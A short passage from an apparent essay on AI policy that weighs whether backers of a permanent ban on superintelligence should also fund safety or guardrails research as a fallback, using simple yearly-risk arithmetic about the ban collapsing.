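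Supporters of a permanent ban might therefore want a defence in case it fails. If work on a safe superintelligence raised the yearly chance of collapse from 0.1% to 0.2%, the ban's chance of lasting a century would fall from 90% to 82%. That is a large added risk for a defence that people would probably never need. If the yearly chance was already 10%, raising it to 10.1% would hardly matter, and people would almost certainly need the defence within a few decades. Supporters could also back work on guardrails alone, which would prepare for a collapse without giving companies a design for superintelligence that they could lobby to build.
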